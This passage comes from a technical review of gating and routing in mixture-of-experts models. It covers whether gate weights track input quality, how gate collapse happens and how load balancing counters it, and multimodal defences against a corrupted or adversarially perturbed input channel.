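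Removing the fusion expert lowers performance by 8.57 points, far more than replacing the gate does. In the full system, the experts train briefly before they and the gate train together. Skipping that first stage lowers performance by 3.60 points, which is also more than replacing the gate does. The experts are still weak when joint training begins, but the text expert's accuracy then rises from 33% to 63% and the fusion expert's from 44% to 74%. So the experts do most of their learning during joint training here, whereas in the finance study joint training damaged them. Joint training seems to need experts that already have some skill, perhaps because the gate can otherwise settle on whichever expert happens to produce the largest scores.

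MiSTER-E instead trains its experts together with the gate and protects each one by giving it its own loss. When Dutta and colleagues removed these separate losses, performance fell by about as much as when they merged the channels' representations before prediction, which lowered it by 2.6 points on IEMOCAP.

### Why a weight is hard to read

The average weights in *ReH-FUSE* are 0.14 for text, 0.13 for audio and 0.73 for fusion. Text and audio get nearly the same weight, although the text expert alone is right 63% of the time and the audio expert only 37%. So the weights don't measure how accurate the experts are, let alone how clean their inputs are.

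An expert's influence depends on the size of its scores as well as its weight. Suppose the text expert scores anger 10 points above sadness, and the fusion expert scores sadness 2 points above anger. With weights of 0.2 for text and 0.8 for fusion, text contributes 2.0 points towards anger and fusion contributes 1.6 towards sadness, so anger wins even though the text expert has only a fifth of the weight. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate's early preferences may reflect the scale of the scores rather than the quality of the evidence.

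The weights vary with the emotion. Audio gets an average weight of 0.21 for angry utterances and 0.08 for neutral ones, while text gets 0.26 for excited utterances and 0.12 for frustrated ones. There is no reason to think recordings are less noisy when people are angry, so a more natural explanation is that the voice carries more information about anger than about a neutral mood. That difference is useful for a gate to learn, but it is unrelated to noise.

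Wen and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling the weights "learned proxies for trust, not calibrated measurements of modality quality" and warning that the weights may become less useful under corruption or distribution shift. They did not test the system with noisy audio, faulty transcripts or missing channels, so it is unknown whether the weights would respond to these.

### Masking most of a channel

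*InstMoE*, by Hu, He and colleagues (2026), describes the kind of experiment missing there. The system rates how positive or negative a speaker's opinion is. It has experts for text, audio and video, and two more that combine text with audio and text with video. Its gate blends the experts' representations before a final network makes the prediction, so no expert supplies a complete prediction to fall back on.

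The experiment masks between 20% and 80% of one channel and records the weights. The table of results, whose caption calls its numbers "preliminary placeholders", lists the share going to audio-related experts as falling from 31.4% to 14.7% when 80% of the audio is masked, while the video and text shares each rise by 7 to 9 percentage points. The accompanying text discusses these numbers as results, but they are not evidence until Hu and colleagues confirm them.

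Even if measurements confirm the numbers, they would show only part of what matters. A long blank stretch is easy to detect, and the gate would already have been trained on missing input, since training removed whole channels at random in about a quarter of cases. The gate would also keep nearly half the audio weight when only a fifth of the audio remained. That might be sensible if the remaining fifth carried most of the emotion, or it might let the blank stretch harm the prediction. Accuracy under masking would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Hu and colleagues don't report it.

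They do report accuracy in another experiment, in which they changed the pitch or speed of the audio or added noise. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on a Chinese dataset and 1.7 on an English one. Without a training objective that pulls the channels' representations of the same clip together, it fell by 5.4 and 6.7 points. They don't report the gate's weights for this experiment, though. The system may have withstood these changes because the gate gave the audio less weight, or because the representations hardly changed. The large effect of the training objective makes the second explanation at least as plausible.

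### Giving the gate an estimate of uncertainty

If a gate doesn't learn to measure quality by itself, a designer can supply a separate estimate. *QA-MoE*, by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), does this for text, audio and video. For each channel, one layer computes a list of numbers that represents the content, and another computes a variance for each number. The quality score is

$$r = \frac{1}{1+v}$$

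where $v$ is the average variance. A variance of 0.25 gives a score of 0.8, and a variance of 4 gives 0.2. A gate mixes the outputs of several small sub-networks into a result for the channel, which the quality score then blends with a fixed fallback:

$$\text{output} = r \times \text{mixed result} + (1-r) \times \text{fallback}$$

The fallback is a list of numbers learned in training, the same for every input. A low audio score replaces the audio with this neutral fallback and leaves the other channels' scores unchanged, whereas in an ordinary mixture, lowering the weight on audio raises the weights on the other experts.

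Nobody labels the quality of the channels. Instead, the system predicts both a rating $\hat y$ and its own uncertainty $s$, and training reduces

$$L = \tfrac12 e^{-s}(y-\hat y)^2 + \tfrac12 s$$

For a given error, this loss is lowest when $e^s$ equals the squared error, so large errors train the system to output high uncertainty. But this uncertainty is for the whole prediction. The loss trains the variances for individual channels only indirectly, through their effect on the final result, and doesn't identify which channel caused an error.

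The quality score appears to matter a great deal. On CMU-MOSI, a set of about 2,200 video clips rated from −3 to +3, removing the score raised the average error from 0.525 to 0.884. Accuracy in telling positive from negative clips fell from 88.8% to 76.2%, though accuracy over seven grades of opinion fell only from 54.5% to 52.1%. The score also tracked corruption well, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The average error was 1.42 for clips scoring below 0.2 and 0.58 for those scoring above 0.8.

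However, the tests used the same kinds of corruption as the training, at strengths up to 0.7. For each training batch, Zhu and colleagues drew a noise strength and a missing rate at random between 0 and 1, then added random noise to the audio and video features, deleted words and removed entire channels. The correlation therefore shows that a system can learn a quality score that measures the kinds of damage it was trained on, which is more than the plain gates above have been shown to do. But each batch seems to have had a single noise strength for all three channels, so the system had little training in telling a noisy channel from two clean ones, except when a channel was missing altogether.

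Zhu and colleagues' results on a test set with mixed noise and missing channels look like scores on clean data, so it would be unwise to rely on them as evidence about unfamiliar damage. They report that a version of QA-MoE trained only on clean data graded 53.6% of clips correctly on this set, ahead of a rival trained on corrupted data, but QA-MoE also scored 53.6% on clean data. The version trained with corruption scored 54.5% on the mixed set, exactly its score with no corruption in a separate grid of tests. In that grid, a noise strength of 0.3 with 20% of channels missing already lowered accuracy to 44.6%.

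Mai, Han and Hu (2026), in *Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution*, give the quality estimator explicit targets. They label pure random noise 0, and a channel whose own prediction is almost perfect should score at least 0.95. Between these extremes they train the estimator only on rankings, so they don't have to choose an exact score for a slightly muffled voice. One clip's audio should score higher than another's if it predicts the correct rating better, and every channel should score higher than a copy with added noise. Removing the estimator and the parts that depend on it lowered two-way accuracy on clean CMU-MOSI clips from 90.1% to 86.4%. The main noise test again used the type of noise from training, though Mai and colleagues report that the system also handles other types.

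### A clean signal is not always a useful one

A designer can also measure signal quality without a learned model. Moon, Pillai and Campbell (2026), in *When Does Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Matter?*, tested whether such measurements affect a system's decisions. Their main task was to recognise stress from speech, video of the face, and heart and skin signals. They scored the audio for clipping and background noise, the video for blur and poor exposure, and the body signals for flat lines and spikes. They trained one expert per channel, froze the experts, and combined them with weights based on the scores.

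Then they shuffled the quality scores among the test examples, so that a noisy recording might get a clean one's score. If the scores help the system choose between experts, shuffling them should make it less accurate. Shuffling made no measurable difference, whether a fixed rule (tested with two kinds of expert) or a learned gate turned the scores into weights. The largest change was a slight increase in accuracy, of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores had almost no correlation with whether an expert was right (about −0.03). On a second dataset, about opinions, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 0.004.

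The weighting rules were able to use better information. When Moon and colleagues made the quality scores follow corruption they had added, shuffling the scores lowered performance by 0.071. When the scores identified the expert that was right, shuffling them lowered it by 0.346. The original scores measured how clean a signal was, but that didn't predict which expert was right.

The stress data exaggerate this a little. The audio expert's accuracy was 0.592, but the experts for body signals and video scored 0.484 and 0.454, where guessing gives 0.5. Clearer input can't help these two if they can't use it. The room for improvement is also smaller than it seems. Moon and colleagues calculate that always picking the best expert in hindsight would add about 0.36, but picking the best of three coin tosses would add nearly the same, 0.375 above guessing, because at least one toss is right 87.5%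 of the time. The opinion data are a fairer test, since the text expert there scored 0.711, and the result was the same.

The shuffling test would be worth applying to QA-MoE. Removing its quality score also changes the architecture, which may by itself make the system do worse. Shuffling the scores would keep the architecture intact and show how much performance depends on matching each score to its own clip.

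### A test that could settle the matter

A tester can check whether a system's weights measure quality by damaging one channel at a time, in ways absent from training, and increasing the damage step by step. Each step should record the weights and the accuracy of the mixture, each expert and a plain average. If the weight on the damaged channel falls as its expert gets worse, and the mixture stays at least as accurate as the best remaining expert, the gate is working as intended. If the weights change but accuracy still collapses, the remaining experts are too weak or the gate responds too late. If accuracy holds while the weights stay the same, the experts account for the robustness.

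*Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) comes close to running this test on medical data. One task is to detect an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, laboratory results and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Each channel supplies an estimate, its precision (the inverse of its variance) and a separate reliability weight between 0 and 1. Training included missing channels but none of the corruptions used in testing.

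The weights' response to damage depended strongly on the channel and could fail when the damage was severe. Palo and colleagues conclude that learning a reliable signal of quality is still an open problem. A good result for one channel is therefore weak evidence about the others, so the test has to cover each one.

The weight alone can also mislead, because what counts in this system is the weight multiplied by the precision. With $r_k$ for the weight of channel $k$ and $\tau_k$ for its precision, the channel's influence on the combined estimate is

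$$\alpha_k = \frac{r_k\tau_k}{1+\sum_m r_m\tau_m}$$

If a channel's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while its precision falls from 10 to 4, their product drops from 4 to 2 and the channel loses influence. Training depends only on this product, so, as Palo and colleagues note, it can't determine what the weight should mean by itself. The emotion systems have the same problem, with the size of an expert's scores in place of precision. A tester therefore has to record how much each channel changes the final prediction, as well as the weight the gate gives it.

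## Gate collapse in small multimodal models and large language models

A gate's weights can also be uninformative because of *gate collapse*, in which training leaves the gate sending almost everything to one or a few experts, whether or not they are the best. Developers of large language models have countered this since 2017, mainly by penalising uneven use of the experts. That remedy suits interchangeable experts, but it can do harm when the experts use different channels and one channel is bad.

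### How a small lead grows

Take two experts with outputs $f$ and $u$. The gate computes a score $s$, and the weight on the first expert is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The mixture is $\hat y = pf + (1-p)u$, and joint training reduces its squared error $L = (y-\hat y)^2$. The chain rule gives three gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = -2p\,(y-\hat y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -2(1-p)(y-\hat y)$$

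$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = -2\,(y-\hat y)(f-u)\,p(1-p)$$

The first two contain the expert's own weight. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the lower-weighted expert receives corrections one-nineteenth as large as the other's, so it learns slowly, and giving it more weight would do little to improve predictions.

One of two equally capable experts can gain weight just because it started with more. Suppose the true value is 10, both experts start by outputting 0, and the initial weights happen to be 0.6 and 0.4. If training adjusts the outputs and the gate's score directly, with a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the outputs to 1.2 and 0.8. Because the outputs now differ, the second step raises the first expert's weight to 0.64, along with raising the outputs to about 2.3 and 1.5.

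The factor $p(1-p)$ in the gate's gradient makes such a lead hard to reverse. It is 0.25 when the weights are equal, 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. For the same outputs and error, the gate's score therefore changes about 25 times more slowly at 0.99 than at 0.5. The gate and both experts also stop learning once the favoured expert predicts well, because all three gradients contain the mixture's error.

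Separate training removes the first problem, since each expert learns from its own error whatever its weight. It doesn't necessarily remove the second. The gate loss that Guo and Hauptmann use for stock returns, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,t)$, has the gradient

$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right)$$

which also shrinks when the gate is lopsided. If the gate gives 0.99 to an expert whose target weight is 0.1, the gradient is 0.067. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence changes the gradient to $p-t$, or 0.89, which is 13 times as large. MoME's router, which learns from known sensor failures, has a loss of this second kind. A designer who worries about a stuck gate therefore has a simple alternative, although with noisy targets it would also change what the gate learns, from an average of log-odds to an average of weights.

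### Seven experts, fewer than two in use

Few studies of multimodal models measure how many experts the gate uses. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (Hussamuddin and Fayyaz, November 2026) does so for a small model that recognises four emotions in IEMOCAP, a dataset of two-person conversations. The model merges text, speech and motion-capture data into one representation. The gate and all seven experts receive this representation, so no expert is dedicated to a single input type. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz left out any penalty for uneven use of the experts because emotion models usually lack one.

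They measured the effective number of experts for each utterance by

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k w_k \log w_k\Big)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of expert $k$. Seven equal weights give 7, and weights of 0.95 and 0.05 give 1.22. They compared the original model with a version in which each channel first draws on the other two through an attention mechanism.

| | Original fusion | Attention between channels |
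|---|---|---|
| Effective experts, three runs | 1.88 | 3.25 |
| Mean accuracy, six runs | 66.5% | 67.8% |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 58.2% and 71.6% | 59.3% and 70.9% |

A low effective number of experts doesn't by itself prove collapse. A gate that put nearly all its weight on one expert, but a different one for each emotion, would score close to 1 on every utterance while using several experts overall. Which expert got the most weight on each utterance is better evidence. In the most lopsided run, two experts got the most weight on 99.1% of the test utterances and three never did. That run also had the highest accuracy of all six runs with the original fusion.

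Using more experts brought no detectable gain in accuracy (p = 0.65), but the experiment could have missed a useful one. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −4.7 to 7.3 points. Because accuracy varied so much between seeds, reliably detecting a true gain of 1.3 points would take roughly 200 runs of each version. One seed lowered the accuracy of both versions, so comparing them seed by seed might have been more sensitive. The attention mechanism changed the experts' input as well as the gate's and added parameters, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

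The original model's accuracy varied by 13 points between seeds, about ten times the 1.28-point advantage of ReH-FUSE's gate over a plain average on the same collection. Other models may vary less, but a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence for either design.

Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that their experts never learned to do different things. That is plausible, since all seven experts had the same input and the same task, with only 3,838 training utterances to learn from. By contrast, a single-channel predictor and a fusion predictor differ from the start because they receive different inputs.

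### Spreading the load in large language models

In a large sparse model, uneven use of the experts wastes hardware as well as parameters. Engineers place the experts on different chips, and when one chip is overloaded, the others may have to wait for it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) limits how many tokens each expert can process per batch. The limit is the number of tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, times a safety margin. With 12,800 tokens, 128 experts and a margin of 1.25, each expert can process 125 tokens. If the router sends an expert 500 tokens, 375 of them skip the layer.

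Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard remedy in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They observed that their gate tended to favour the same few experts, which then learned faster and received still more weight. To counter this, they summed the weights the gate gave each expert over a batch and penalised the squared coefficient of variation of these sums (their variance divided by the square of their mean). They added a second penalty to even out the number of examples per expert, since two experts could have equal sums even if one received a few examples with large weights and the other received many with small ones.

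The Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert, replaces both with one *load-balancing loss*:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. Because $f_i$ comes from counting tokens, it has no useful gradient, so training acts through $P_i$ and lowers the router's probabilities most for the busiest experts. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main training objective.

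An even load across experts doesn't show that the router has learned anything. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) reports that loads in two small Switch models differed by about 10% without the balancing loss and by less than 0.4% with it. In both cases the router barely favored any expert on a given input, so the choice was close to random. The 10% difference also shows that leaving out the loss doesn't always cause severe collapse.

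Another penalty, the *router z-loss*, addresses numerical instability. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, introduced it to keep the router's scores small:

$$L_z = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_{ij}}\Big)^2$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the score of expert $j$ for token $i$ and $B$ is the number of tokens. Scores of 102.94 and 100 give the same weights as 2.94 and 0, about 0.95 and 0.05, but the penalty is about 10,600 instead of 9. Large scores are risky because computers round large numbers more coarsely, and the exponential magnifies the rounding error. The z-loss does not require even use. Scores of −0.05 and −3.00 also give weights of 0.95 and 0.05, with a penalty of almost zero.

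All three training runs with the z-loss were stable, compared with four of six without it, and quality rose slightly. If each run had a two-thirds chance of being stable anyway, all three would be stable 30% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the z-loss helps. The comparison does show that stable training need not reduce quality. By contrast, limiting the size of training updates also stabilised all three runs but made the model far worse.

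A balancing loss adds a gradient that can interfere with the one that improves predictions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that reduces this interference. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score only when choosing which experts to run. After every training step, the bias falls by a fixed amount if the expert was overloaded and rises by the same amount if it was underused. Suppose experts A and B have scores of 0.60 and 0.58, and the router can choose only one. If A's bias is −0.02 and B's is +0.01, their adjusted scores are 0.58 and 0.59, so the router chooses B. B's weight in the output still comes from its original score, so the bias affects which experts run but does not directly change how much each result counts. DeepSeek also kept a very small balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

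### Routing in newer open-weight models

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models that still use this bias method. Each expert layer in the larger model has 384 routed experts, six of which run for each token, plus one separate expert that runs for every token. The small balancing loss remains, with a weight of 0.0001. In the first three expert layers, a fixed function of the token's identity chooses the experts, so those layers have no learned choice that could collapse.

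Even so, the training error sometimes jumped suddenly. DeepSeek's engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. They fixed the problem by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the network's parameters while computing everything else with the current ones. This breaks the immediate feedback between the router and the rest of the network. It slows training by about 20% while active, so the system switches it on only after a jump. The engineers also capped some values inside the experts. They say they don't fully understand why either technique works.

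According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), Qwen3's largest model instead balances the use of its 128 experts over the whole training batch. This matters because a short text about code may need only a few experts, while a large batch is varied enough to use them all.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a multimodal model of about a trillion parameters, changes the gradient used to train the router. Sparse models often rescale the weights of the chosen experts to add up to one. If the router chooses only one expert, that expert's weight is always 1, so small changes in the scores affect neither the output nor the gradient. Intern-S1-Pro still uses only the chosen experts to compute the output, but it calculates the router's gradient from the full softmax over all experts. Training can then also change the scores of experts that weren't chosen,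 although the gradient still contains no direct information about what those experts would have produced.

### Routes that change during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, routing can also fail for a reason unrelated to uneven use of the experts. The model first generates answers, and training then makes the well-scored ones more likely. Developers usually run different software for the two steps, and tiny numerical differences between them can change which experts the router picks. If a token had a probability of 0.50 during generation but 0.40 during training because the router picked a different expert, the training software treats the difference as a change in the model's behaviour, even though the parameters are the same.

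*Rollout Routing Replay*, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), records the experts chosen during generation and reuses them in training. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this reuse the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning. *Relax* (2026), however, found that it reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, but that the model's reward rose the same way with or without it.

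Recorded routes also go out of date as the router learns, so *PR2* (2026) predicts how the router will change over the next few updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) instead lets the training software choose its own routes and uses how much the routing has changed to decide which answers to learn from.

A gate that always blends two predictions is much less sensitive to this problem. When the weights are even, a change of 0.01 in the score changes the weight by only 0.0025. The same change can switch which expert is used in a system that picks only one, as MoME does for each object.

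### Why balancing can work against channel selection

Guo and Hauptmann had a different problem with joint training, which was noisy and entangled and weakened both experts. They don't report that the gate settled on one of them. Their experts also aren't interchangeable, so a heavy weight on the factors expert may be right when the news is irrelevant.

A balancing loss would penalise that weight. In a blend, both experts always run, so the average weights can stand in for both $f_i$ and $P_i$. Leaving out $\alpha$, two experts with average weights of 0.95 and 0.05 score

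$$2\,(0.95^2 + 0.05^2) = 1.81$$

compared with 1 for an even split. Training would therefore push weight back towards the noisy channel.

How far it pushes depends on the scale of the prediction error. In the earlier example of dilution, returns had a standard deviation of 1 and fusion added a chance component with a standard deviation of 0.03. With weight $p$ on the factors expert, the chance component and a balancing loss with $\alpha = 0.01$ together add

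$$0.0009\,(1-p)^2 + 0.02\,\big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)$$

to the loss. Without the second term the best weight is 1, and with it the best weight is 0.51. The penalty has removed nearly all of the gate's preference. If the task were instead to estimate a distance, and fog added an error with a standard deviation of 4 metres to the fusion prediction, the same penalty would lower the best weight only from 1 to 0.999. A coefficient that works well in a language model may thus be harmless in one multimodal system and ruinous in another.

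The penalty also applies to the average over a batch, so the gate can still strongly prefer one expert in individual cases. A gate that gives the first expert 0.95 in half the cases and 0.05 in the other half has average weights of 0.5 and incurs no extra penalty. The conflict arises when a channel is bad throughout the batch, such as when every image comes from the same foggy drive. Mixing conditions within a batch reduces the conflict, but can't help if a channel is nearly always uninformative.

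DeepSeek's bias method would change nothing in a blend of two experts, because it affects only which experts run. In a system like MoME, it could send objects to the wrong expert. With the cameras off, every object should go to the lidar expert, but the method would treat that expert as overloaded and raise the camera expert's bias until some objects went there instead. MoME needs no balancing, because the correct choices in its training cases already use all three experts equally.

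*Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) claims more generally that the gradient of a balancing loss opposes the prediction gradient that trains the router. The proof treats every balancing loss as the inverse of the entropy of the weights, assumes that experts never output negative numbers, and leaves out the sign of the prediction error. In the two-expert case above, the two gradients conflict when moving weight to the neglected expert would increase the error, but they agree when it would reduce the error.

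Their alternative trains a small network for each expert to estimate the probability that the model gives to the true label, and uses the estimates as weights. Like Guo and Hauptmann's method, this trains the gate on known outcomes. But the loss uses the same target for every expert chosen for an example. The gate can learn from this target which examples are easy, but unlike the finance study's target, it doesn't directly indicate which expert did better on a given example.

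A designer can often tell collapse from a justified preference for one expert by training the system several times from different starting points. If the favoured expert changes from run to run, the preference is probably due to chance. If it stays the same, the designer can test the neglected expert alone on held-out data and compare it with a copy trained by itself. If the copy does much better, joint training left the expert undertrained.

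### When one channel learns faster than another

The same kind of starvation can happen inside a single fusion predictor, without any gate. In 2020 Weiyao Wang, Du Tran and Matt Feiszli reported that multi-channel video classifiers often did worse than the best single-channel classifier. They attributed this partly to channels overfitting at different rates under a single training schedule. In 2022 Yu Huang and colleagues proved for a simplified network that channels can compete during joint training, so the network learns to use only some of them.

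For example, suppose a fusion predictor outputs $ax_1 + bx_2$, where the first channel equals the true value $y$ and the second equals $y/2$. Either channel alone is enough to predict $y$ exactly. If $a$ and $b$ start at zero, the gradient for $a$ is always twice that for $b$, because the first channel's values are twice as large. Training ends at $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, where no error is left to learn from. If the first channel then fails and reads zero, the prediction falls to a fifth of the true value. A predictor trained on the second channel alone would have reached $b = 2$ and would still predict $y$ exactly.

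This is another reason to keep single-channel predictors and train them separately. Doing so doesn't protect the fusion predictor, which may come to rely mostly on one channel and then add little to the mixture.

In sparse models that process images and text, load balancing can add to the competition. Bo, Li and colleagues point out in *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs* that image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens but carry less information each. Because balancing is based on token counts, it tends to give most experts to images. If 90% of tokens came from images and each of 64 experts handled only images or only text, equal loads would leave about six experts for text.

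The method sorts the experts into groups by how much text each receives, balances the load only within groups, and steers different groups towards different channels. Across four models, average performance rose by 0.9% on tasks with images and 4.2% on tasks with text alone, compared with ordinary routing. In a model with 64 experts, reserving half strictly for text and half strictly for images lowered performance by 3.9% on tasks with images and 26.2% on tasks with text alone. These models started from trained language models, so the strict division probably cut text off from experts already trained to process it.

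### When using fewer experts filters out noise

Concentrating on a few experts can also help. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares a set of specialists with a single dense model that uses every feature for every input. In its theory, each input belongs to one of several tasks, each task depends on its own block of features, and all features contain random noise. A specialist uses only its own block, while the dense model also takes in noise from the other blocks and so has to give every feature less influence.

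Suppose all tasks are equally common, each has one relevant feature, and both the useful signal in a feature and the noise have a variance of 1. Sun and colleagues' formulas then give the specialists an expected squared error of 0.50, however many tasks there are. The dense model's error is 0.67 with two tasks and 0.91 with ten. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1, so with ten tasks, noise leaves the dense model only slightly better than that.

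To test the idea on real data, classifiers were trained on the internal activations of a small language model, T5-small, and strong noise was then added. On three of four text datasets, the mixture lost less performance than any of three dense classifiers. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, it lost 7.7%, compared with 10.3% for the best dense classifier. On AG News, which sorts news by topic, the mixture did worst, losing 7.8% compared with 3.9% for the best alternative. For images, a sparse model had an accuracy of 59.7% under the heaviest noise, compared with 46.6% for a dense model, though they had scored almost the same on clean images. The sparse model received higher-resolution images, which may explain part of the difference.

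The theory concerns noise spread over all features, whereas a failed sensor or irrelevant news damages one channel. Even so, a specialist has the same protection as a single-channel predictor. Balancing would weaken that protection if it forced the router to send inputs to the wrong specialists.

The advantage also depends on the router choosing correctly when its input is noisy. Sun and colleagues prove that a simple classifier can learn to route almost perfectly when the tasks use separate blocks of features. They also analyse a disturbance that resembles another task's features and is stronger than the real signal. The router then picks the wrong specialist, which ignores the block containing the useful evidence. The dense model still uses that block, so it does better in some of these cases.

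## Inputs that look reliable but mislead

Sun and colleagues' router failed when a disturbance resembled a real signal. The same problem arises whenever a misleading channel looks reliable. A photograph may have a wrong caption, a hospital may file a scan with another patient's lab results, or someone may alter an input on purpose. Measures of signal quality don't help in these cases, because every channel is complete and clear.

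### One disturbance, two effects

Most gates take in the very channel they have to judge. Let $f$ be the prediction from the clean channel alone, $u$ the fusion prediction and $p$ the weight on $f$, so the mixture is $\hat y = pf + (1-p)u$. A small change in the other channel leaves $f$ alone but alters both $u$ and $p$:

$$d\hat y = (1-p)\,du + (f-u)\,dp$$

The first term is the damage to the fusion predictor, and giving fusion a low weight reduces it. The second term is the damage done through the gate. It grows with the difference between the two predictions, so the gate is most vulnerable when the choice of weights matters most.

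In the earlier example of a pedestrian 10 metres away, the clean predictor output 9 and the fusion predictor output 5. The gate weighted them 0.9 and 0.1, so the mixture output 8.6. If a disturbance lowers the fusion output to 2 but doesn't change the gate's weights, the mixture falls only to 8.3. If it also reverses the weights, the mixture falls to 2.7.

Hiding the suspect channel from the gate would remove the second term, but the gate could then learn only how useful the channel usually is, not whether it is misleading on the current input. Capping the weight on fusion is a compromise. A cap of 0.5 would keep the mixture in the example at 5.5 or higher, but the system would also use the channel less when it is good.

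### Fusion models with one corrupted channel

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, used a simple linear model to demonstrate a related weakness in fusion predictors without a gate. The true value is $\beta_1z_1 + \beta_2z_2 + \beta_3z_3$. The first source contains $z_1$ and $z_3$, and the second contains $z_2$ and $z_3$. The model can therefore take the shared quantity $z_3$ from either source or both, with any weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ that add up to $\beta_3$. Every such split fits clean data perfectly, so training on clean data does not favor a split that is safe when one source is noisy.

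If noise with variance 1 affects every number in one source, the expected squared error is $\beta_1^2 + g_1^2$ when the first source is noisy and $\beta_2^2 + g_2^2$ when the second is. If the three $\beta$s are 1, 2 and 3, the errors are as follows.

| Weights $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Noise in the first source | Noise in the second source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
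| 2 and 1 | 5 | 5 |

Training with noise in both sources at once leads to the even split. Kim and Ghosh get the smallest worst-case error, shown in the last row, by corrupting one source at a time and training on whichever corruption does more harm.

They tested this on a detector that finds cars with a camera and a lidar. On the easiest cars, the detector's average precision was 76.4 with clean data and 47.4 with random noise in the more sensitive source. Training with noise in both sources raised the noisy score to 61.5, and training with noise in one source at a time raised it to 71.7, with almost no loss on clean data. On harder cars, however, training with one noisy source at a time lowered the clean score from 72.7 to 67.1. With a different fusion layer, training with noise in both sources gave the higher score on the easiest cars (74.2 against 68.2).

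An *adversarial perturbation*, a size-limited change to the input chosen to make the model's error as large as possible, is a harsher test than random noise. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of perturbing one of three input channels. One of their models names the action in a kitchen video from the images, the motion between frames and the sound. It normally got 59.0% of the verbs right, but no more than 0.2% when any one channel was perturbed.

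Averaging three single-channel predictors was no safer, with at most 0.4% correct. Two of the predictors were working normally, but the average used raw scores, so the perturbed predictor could outweigh them with very large scores. An expert in the emotion systems can do the same. Giving each predictor one vote would prevent this whenever the two unperturbed predictors agree.

Yang and colleagues built a defence that resembles a mixture of experts. It has four fusion experts: one uses all three channels, and each of the others leaves out a different one. The gate, which they call an odd-one-out network, compares the channels' features and estimates the probability that each channel is the perturbed one, or that none is. If the sound seems inconsistent with the other channels, the gate gives most of the weight to the expert that doesn't use sound.

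As with MoME's sensor failures, the designers cause the faults in training, so they know the right answer for the gate. The networks that extract features from each channel stay frozen, and only the gate and the fusion train on perturbed examples. These are the shares of verbs each system got right:

| | No perturbation | Images perturbed | Motion perturbed | Sound perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
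| Ordinary fusion | 59.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary gate, trained on perturbed data | 60.9% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 21.3% |
| Odd-one-out gate | 61.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Fusion of the two intact channels | – | 55.8% | 50.0% | 53.9% |

The last row shows roughly what a perfect gate could achieve. The odd-one-out gate comes within 8 points of it, even though the perturbations were designed against the whole defence and could target the gate as well as the experts. For car detection, ordinary fusion fell from 93.5 to between 1.6 and 14.3, while the defended system scored between 85.1 and 89.8. On clean data, the defended system scored 90.6, about 3 points below ordinary fusion.

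### When disagreement identifies the bad channel

The defence relies on at most one channel being wrong. If three channels put a pedestrian at 10, 10 and 5 metres, the third must then be the wrong one.

In practice the channels measure different quantities, so the gate has to learn what agreement looks like. It does this better when the channels overlap more. In the driving data, the camera image and two depth maps are highly redundant, and the gate identified the perturbed channel in 94% to 98% of cases. In the kitchen videos, where the channels have less in common, it did so in 73% to 89% of cases and wrongly flagged a channel in a third of the unperturbed cases. Those false alarms did little harm because the remaining two channels were usually sufficient. But designers add a channel mainly for information that the others lack, and a channel that shares less with the others is harder to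 check.

Comparing the predictions of single-channel models worked less well than comparing their features. In the kitchen videos, comparing predictions identified only 41% to 55% of perturbed channels. A prediction leaves out context that might reveal a conflict.

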